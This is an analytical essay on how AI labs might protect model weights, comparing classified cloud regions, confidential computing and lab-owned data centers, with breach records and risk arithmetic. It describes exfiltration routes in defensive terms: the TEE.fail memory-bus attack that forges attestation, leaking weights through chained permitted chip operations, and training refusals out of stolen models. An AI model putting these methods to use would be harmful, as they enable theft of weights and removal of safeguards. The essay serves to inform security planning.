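Suppose, with invented figures, that a foreign service has a 5 percent chance each year of stealing a model from a commercial region and a 0.1 percent chance of stealing the same model from a classified one. If the two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5.1 percent. The classified copy makes the weights slightly less safe because it is one more place to steal them from. Making the classified region perfectly secure would only lower the combined risk to 5 percent, while halving the risk in the commercial region would lower it to about 2.6 percent.

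Claude also ran outside classified networks, in the three cloud providers' commercial regions, and in June 2025 it received authorization for government work at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which don't require an air gap. Anthropic also has to keep its own copies of the weights, because it trains each new model outside the classified network before handing it over.

Claude Gov is a harder case, since Anthropic built it only for national security customers. A thief who broke into a commercial region wouldn't find those exact weights. But a lab usually makes a specialized model by training a general one a little further, and if Anthropic did so here, the commercial weights would contain most of what makes Claude Gov valuable. The thief would lack the adaptation to intelligence work but could replace it with some extra training. The commercial model's refusals wouldn't be much of an obstacle either,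 because researchers have repeatedly trained refusals out of models whose weights they had.

Classified protection lowers the risk to a model only if it covers every copy, including training checkpoints and whatever the lab keeps for building the next version. The lab would have to train the model inside the classified network, or move it in and destroy every copy left outside, and could not sell it to the public from an ordinary region. No known deployment meets these conditions. The labs brought in models they had trained elsewhere, and in most cases they were also selling close relatives of those models to anyone with an account.

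## Are model weights enough like classified secrets?

The labs that put models on classified networks wanted government customers, so their choice is weak evidence that those networks keep secrets. The argument's second premise, that agencies' secrets have been safe on infrastructure the providers built, has to be supported by the record of the classified regions. The third premise has to extend that record to weights, which a lab uses constantly and often depends on for revenue.

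### The record since 2014

There seem to be no publicly known thefts from an Amazon, Microsoft or Google classified region by the provider's staff or through its software. Secrets may still have been stolen from one in other ways, because an authorized user such as Jack Teixeira can walk out with documents even if the provider does everything right.

The record covers twelve years but few regions. Amazon's four regions, Microsoft's two classified clouds and Google's air-gapped system have operated for about 40 years in total, counting each from the date it opened or received authorization. A statistical rule of thumb is that an event that has not happened in n years could still have a yearly rate as high as 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Here that is 3/40, or 7.5 percent per cloud per year. At that rate, a lab that kept its weights in such a region for five years would have about a one in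 three chance of losing them.

I expect the true rate to be much lower, mainly because of the air gap, the vetting and the guards. The record itself adds only a little evidence for this. The calculation also assumes that every theft becomes public. If only half did, the upper limit would be 15 percent.

Some thefts go unrecorded because nobody notices them. In 2016 a CIA programmer, Joshua Schulte, copied a large collection of hacking tools from one of the agency's closed networks. The agency found out about a year later, when WikiLeaks began to publish them. An internal CIA review estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, and concluded that if a foreign state had taken the tools and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known. The theft did not involve Amazon's cloud, but it is relevant because the CIA signed the first classified cloud contract and because the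 upper estimate is several times the size of a large model.

Officials can also know about a theft and say nothing. The executive order on classification forbids them to classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment, but it lets them classify the weaknesses of national security systems. An account of a breach would usually reveal such a weakness. Officials might also keep quiet so that the thief thinks nobody has noticed. The congressional intelligence committees might hear about the theft, but a lab choosing a cloud provider would not.

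Inspectors general publish findings about classified work, but with the important parts removed. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the Defense Department's internal watchdog, reported on how officials share sensitive information outside government networks. The report had Secret markings and was released with redactions. NavyCRF's *Combatant commands mishandled classified mobile devices, audit finds* describes another heavily redacted audit. It found that several military commands had no accurate inventory of their classified mobile devices, and neither did the Defense Information Systems Agency, which assesses the providers' IL6 clouds.

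### The Cloud One breach

Outsiders can see more of what happens on unclassified military clouds than on classified ones. Stone and Satter (2026) reported on November 27, in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, that intruders had broken into the Air Force's main cloud platform, which combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google. One of its applications collects air defense radar data from across North America, and another tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force sites. The reporters could not determine who the hackers were or whether they had stolen anything.

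An anonymous source in the Associated Press's *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026) called the breach a minor nuisance and said it had not affected any classified systems. The AP reports that the break-in happened in early 2026, while Reuters' sources say the Air Force discovered it within the past month or so. If both are right, the hackers may have had access for most of the year.

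Head Topics' *Hackers breach Air Force Cloud One platform, prompting Cyber Command investigation* (2026), which merges several news accounts, adds that, according to one source, the hackers used a software vulnerability to reach the control plane. It isn't clear whether the faulty software came from a provider, a contractor or the Air Force. In response, the Air Force blocked updates to applications already on the platform, so its staff couldn't install fixes just as the technology industry was disclosing a new batch of serious flaws.

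Cloud One had an authorization to operate, and auditors had already questioned it. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with Security Requirements* (2023) examined five military systems on commercial clouds and found that the officials who authorized them had not reviewed all the required documents about the providers' risks. It recommended that the officials responsible for Cloud One and one other system reconsider their authorizations. The government's oversight website still lists that recommendation as open.

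The audit covered only five systems. Nextgov's *Pentagon didn't check risks before authorizing cloud services, watchdog finds* (2023) notes that they were not a statistical sample, and nobody has shown that a full review would have prevented the breach. Still, the audit gives labs a reason to be less sure that an authorization proves careful reading. Labs should also discount operators' own claims. In a commentary published eight days before the audit, Cloud One's leaders boasted of a "100% success rate" against about 10 million intrusion attempts a year, according to IBTimes UK's *US Air Force's Cloud One Reportedly Hacked* (2026).

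Other known failures on government clouds look more like carelessness by customers and their contractors:

- In 2017 the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton left 28 gigabytes of files connected with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency open to anyone on an Amazon server. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon leak* reports the agency's statement that none of it was classified and that the server had no direct connection to classified networks.
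- In 2023 a Defense Department server exposed background information on people with clearances for about two weeks before an outside researcher noticed, according to The Stack.
- In May 2026 a contractor for the government's civilian cyber defense agency put passwords for AWS GovCloud in a public code repository, according to TJS Security Command Center's *CISA Contractor Exposed AWS GovCloud Credentials and DevSecOps Pipeline Details* (2026), a company briefing that relies on the blog Krebs on Security.

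An air gap would have limited all three incidents, because a password is of little use to someone who can't reach the login page. The incidents slightly support the second premise, since the provider's staff don't appear as thieves in any of them. They also give a lab reason to worry about its own security, because labs make the same kinds of mistakes and would do so with or without their provider's help.

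### Weights compared with documents

Even if classified cloud regions have a good enough security record, that record comes from protecting documents, databases and messages. A lab also needs to know whether model weights are easier or harder to protect.

| | Model weights | Intelligence documents | Easier to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Terabytes | Usually a few megabytes or less each | Weights |
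| Copies | A few, or thousands if the lab sells the model | Many, across several agencies | Depends on the lab |
| Decryption | Continuous while the model runs | When someone opens the file | Documents |
| People who need them | Perhaps a few dozen | Sometimes thousands | Weights |
| Programs that need them | Research code that changes daily | Databases and viewers that change slowly | Documents |
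| Useful life | Months to a few years | Often decades | Weights |
| Value of a part | Little, unless it is nearly everything | Each page can matter | Weights |

The **size** of model weights protects them on a network, where a limit on outgoing data can stretch a theft over months. Size does little against someone who has access and storage media, as Schulte's case shows. Rounding the weights from 16 bits per number to 4 would also shrink the file to a quarter of its size.

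**The number of copies** depends on what the lab does with the model. If each group of chips that holds a full copy writes 5,000 tokens a second, a lab that sells a trillion tokens a day needs about 2,300 copies running at once. A lab that uses the model only for its own research might need a few dozen. A server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips has about 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold a full copy of a one-terabyte model, so a technician who could read that server's memory would have all the weights.

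Documents are easier to keep encrypted than model weights. An agency can keep a report encrypted for years and decrypt it only for the ten minutes an analyst spends reading it. Guo and Tomlinson explain that a chip often has to load a model's parameters again for each token it produces, so the weights stay readable in memory for as long as the model is running.

On the other hand, no person ever has to read model weights, so a lab could in principle run a model for years without anyone seeing them. This is probably the biggest advantage a lab has over an agency. An analyst who reads a report can remember it or photograph the screen, which encryption can't prevent, but nobody can memorize a trillion numbers.

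In practice, people and programs still need access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues write that training, running, and fine-tuning a model all require it, as does mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. The researchers who do this work constantly write new code, and any of it could contain a mistake or a hidden instruction to copy the weights. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so technicians are always going in and out. A lab can keep the number of people responsible for the weights far below the number who read intelligence reports, but it can't get the number of other people and programs that need access anywhere near zero.

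Weights have a shorter **useful life** than classified secrets. The executive order on classification normally makes documents public within 10 or 25 years, though the names of spies stay secret for longer. A lab's lead over its rivals tends to disappear within a year or two, so a provider has to protect a model for much less time. There are two exceptions, and I think both are serious. A model that is good at breaking into computers remains useful to a thief after better models exist, until defenders have fixed the flaws it can find. And if a lab is close to automating its own research, a rival might gain a lot from a head start of only a few months.

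Partial theft is also less damaging to an AI lab than to an intelligence agency. One page of a report may name an agent, but a tenth of a model's weights would not give a thief a tenth of its ability, because the model passes data through dozens of layers in order and doesn't work if some are missing. A thief who had nearly all of the weights could probably train replacements for the rest. However, an agency can limit a theft by dividing its secrets into compartments, while a lab can't keep half of a model somewhere else and still use it.

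Much of what a rival would want from a lab isn't weights. Thiergart and colleagues also count the research and software that could help an adversary build a comparable model. These are ordinary documents and code, small enough to email, like the files Linwei Ding took from Google. Weights are easier to protect because they are large and people don't need to read them, but neither advantage applies to these files.

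I conclude that the third premise is fairly sound for a model that a lab uses only internally, because its weights are easier to guard than an agency's reports in most of the ways that matter. The premise is weak for a model on sale to the public, because there are thousands of copies of the weights and the machines that hold them have to process requests from strangers.

### Capacity, price and research speed

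Even where the comparison holds, a classified region has to be big enough. Amazon's $50 billion plan for government AI would add about 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, which is about 1.4 times that of Colossus 2, the largest single AI data center. The research organization Epoch AI put Colossus 2, the largest then operating, at about 946 megawatts in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026).

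Amazon has to spread that capacity over its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. An even split would leave the Top Secret regions with about 430 megawatts, less than half the power of Colossus 2, shared by all the agencies that use them. A frontier lab could not move in without crowding out the customers Amazon is building the capacity for. At Amazon's cost per megawatt, a separate isolated region as large as Colossus 2 would cost about $36 billion.

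IL6 requires dedicated infrastructure, so the provider can't use machines from its commercial cloud when demand rises. Commercial clouds are cheap partly because thousands of customers share spare capacity, and a closed region loses most of that benefit. If its chips are in use half the time and a commercial region's are in use three quarters of the time, each hour of use costs 1.5 times as much, before adding the cost of security.

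Amazon doesn't publish prices for its classified regions, but GovCloud, which is less isolated, gives a hint. Its price lists have put one common machine about a quarter above the price in Virginia. Amazon also offered American intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits, according to *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026). Price seems to matter to agencies too, though companies give credits for many reasons.

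Classified regions also offer fewer services than commercial ones and get new products later. Microsoft's Top Secret cloud opened with about 60 services, when the company advertised more than 200 in its commercial cloud, and GPT-4 reached the Top Secret cloud about 14 months after its public release. The missing services would matter little to an AI lab, which mainly needs chips, storage and a fast network. Late delivery of each new generation of chips would be a serious problem, and agencies' experience is a poor guide to that risk because they have rarely needed so many chips.

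Slower research may be the largest drawback of protecting weights like classified secrets, though there seem to be no public measurements of it. If a fraction f of a lab's research needs direct access to the weights, and security makes that part take k times as long, the whole takes (1 − f) + f × k times as long. For example, if f is 20 percent and k is 3, the research takes 1.4 times as long, so ten months of work take fourteen. If f is 50 percent and k is still 3, they take twenty.

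The SL5 draft tries to keep f small by letting experiments run outside the Weight Enclave, where confined code doesn't need full human review. Whether this works depends on how much research can be done without access to the weights. Interpretability research needs that access, and slowing it down would hold back one of the kinds of research that might show whether a model is safe. A lab three months ahead of its rivals could lose its lead by following these rules, so few labs are likely to adopt them alone.

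### Confidential computing

Because machines use weights and people don't need to read them, weights resemble a cryptographic key more than a report. Banks and governments keep their most important keys in tamper-resistant devices that use a key without ever releasing it. Confidential computing tries to do something similar for a whole AI server. In the commercial version, as in the SL5 draft's, the AI chip has to prove its identity and firmware before the lab releases the weights. But the commercial version also depends on the server's main processor, which adds these steps:

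1. When a rented server starts, the processor sets aside a sealed area of memory that even the server's own administrator can't open. It signs a fingerprint of the software in that area, using a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
2. The signed answers from the processor and the AI chip must include a random number that the lab has just sent, so an attacker can't replay old ones.
3. If both answers are right, the lab sends the key to the weights in a form that only the sealed area can open.
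4. The sealed area decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the trip to the AI chip.

The protection slows finished models only slightly. In tests on Nvidia's H100, the generation before Blackwell, typical language model queries ran less than 7 percent slower. Protecting training across thousands of chips is harder because every link between them must also be encrypted.

This addresses much of Habryka's worry, because if the provider's staff swapped in a different machine, it would fail the lab's check and never receive the key.

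**Physical attacks** are the main gap. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix announced an attack called TEE.fail. They put a small device, built from under $1,000 of parts, between a server's processor and its memory sticks and recorded the traffic. The processor encrypts that traffic, but the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers used these repetitions to work out secrets, including, in some cases, the signing keys from step 1.

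Someone who has a signing key can make an unprotected computer pass the lab's check, and the lab then sends over the key to the weights. The researchers showed that this also undermines the protections on Nvidia's chips, because the check of the chip depends on the processor beside it. They never had to read the AI chip's memory. Guo and Tomlinson describe how the manufacturer builds that memory into the same package as the chip, which would make it much harder to tap.

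The attack needs physical access to the server and control of its software. An outside hacker rarely has both, but a provider's own team has both every day. A lab could partly defend against this by accepting signatures only from processors whose installation it had watched, sealing the racks, and posting its own guards. With those measures, confidential computing still protects the weights from the thousands of employees who could otherwise reach them from a desk, but not from the few who can get to the rack.

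Someone can also leak the weights by combining permitted operations. The computer that gives an AI chip its work may be allowed to make the chip add two lists of numbers and to send out finished answers. If it made the chip add the weights to a list of zeros, the sum would be the weights themselves. It could then send them as an answer to a customer, who could be the thief, and each step would look normal.

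Thiergart and colleagues see two promising ways to stop this. In a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, the chip's firmware checks the whole sequence of tasks as well as each task, and the design does not trust the main processor. The other way is to combine many small operations into a few large programs that the lab has verified in advance, and let the chip run only those. A lab could do this without waiting for a chip company, but its engineers would have to rewrite and recheck the programs whenever the model's design changed.

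There are smaller gaps as well. Guo and Tomlinson mention chips that don't properly clear their memory between customers, and research in which attackers badly reduced a model's accuracy by flipping bits in a chip's memory. Keeping the weights secret does not prevent the second attack, which is a kind of sabotage.

Security specialists seem to think the approach important and unfinished. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research what AI security needed most. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Several people involved in the study work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to labs, and they disclosed this. Irregular doesn't sell chips, so I doubt the affiliation affected these two rankings much.

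Chip companies need years to change a design, so a lab that wants stronger protection by 2029 has to persuade them now. Until then, the choice between confidential computing and the classified model depends partly on which attackers the lab worries about most. The classified model relies on vetted people and has a track record, though a limited one. Confidential computing requires less trust in people, but nobody has yet tested it for long against a hostile state that could get into the building.

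### A lab's own data centers

A lab could also leave the provider out by owning the machines. This is possible at the largest scale, because Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceX's xAI, and Google trains Gemini in data centers that it owns. There are intermediate arrangements too:

| Arrangement | Who controls the building | Who administers the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud region | Provider | Provider |
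| Site that a provider builds for one lab | Provider | Provider, under terms the lab can negotiate |
| Lab's servers in a rented building | Landlord | Lab |
| Lab's own data center | Lab | Lab |

The last column matters most. Each server has a small separate processor that lets an administrator restart it remotely, change its startup settings and install firmware, even while the main system is off. Guo and Tomlinson describe several known weaknesses in these processors, and an attacker who controls one can plant software that survives a complete reinstallation. The provider controls these processors in a rented region, while a lab that owns its servers controls them itself and has to secure them.

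A lab that owns its data centers no longer has to trust a cloud provider, which is a real gain if that provider builds competing models. It still has to trust builders, chip suppliers and the technicians who replace failed parts. It also loses the provider's experience. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have spent about two decades defending huge data centers with large teams, while most labs are young companies that build as quickly as they can. If a lab's own security is worse than its provider's, leaving the provider could easily help a foreign state steal the weights.

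Few labs can raise tens of billions of dollars for a site before it earns anything, while renting lets a lab spread the cost over years. A lab that builds its own site would also need SCIF-grade construction from the start, since it can't easily add shielded walls around machines that are already running.

Renting makes it harder for an insider to steal the weights if the provider runs the building and the lab alone holds the keys. A thief on the lab's staff would have trouble getting to the servers, and a thief on the provider's staff would have trouble getting the keys. In a lab's own data center, one employer controls both kinds of access, and one badly chosen administrator might have both. The lab would have to separate them itself by assigning the building and the keys to different teams, with managers who don't report to the same person until near the top. That separation is harder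 to maintain inside a company of a few thousand people, where the same executives can overrule both teams when a training run is late.
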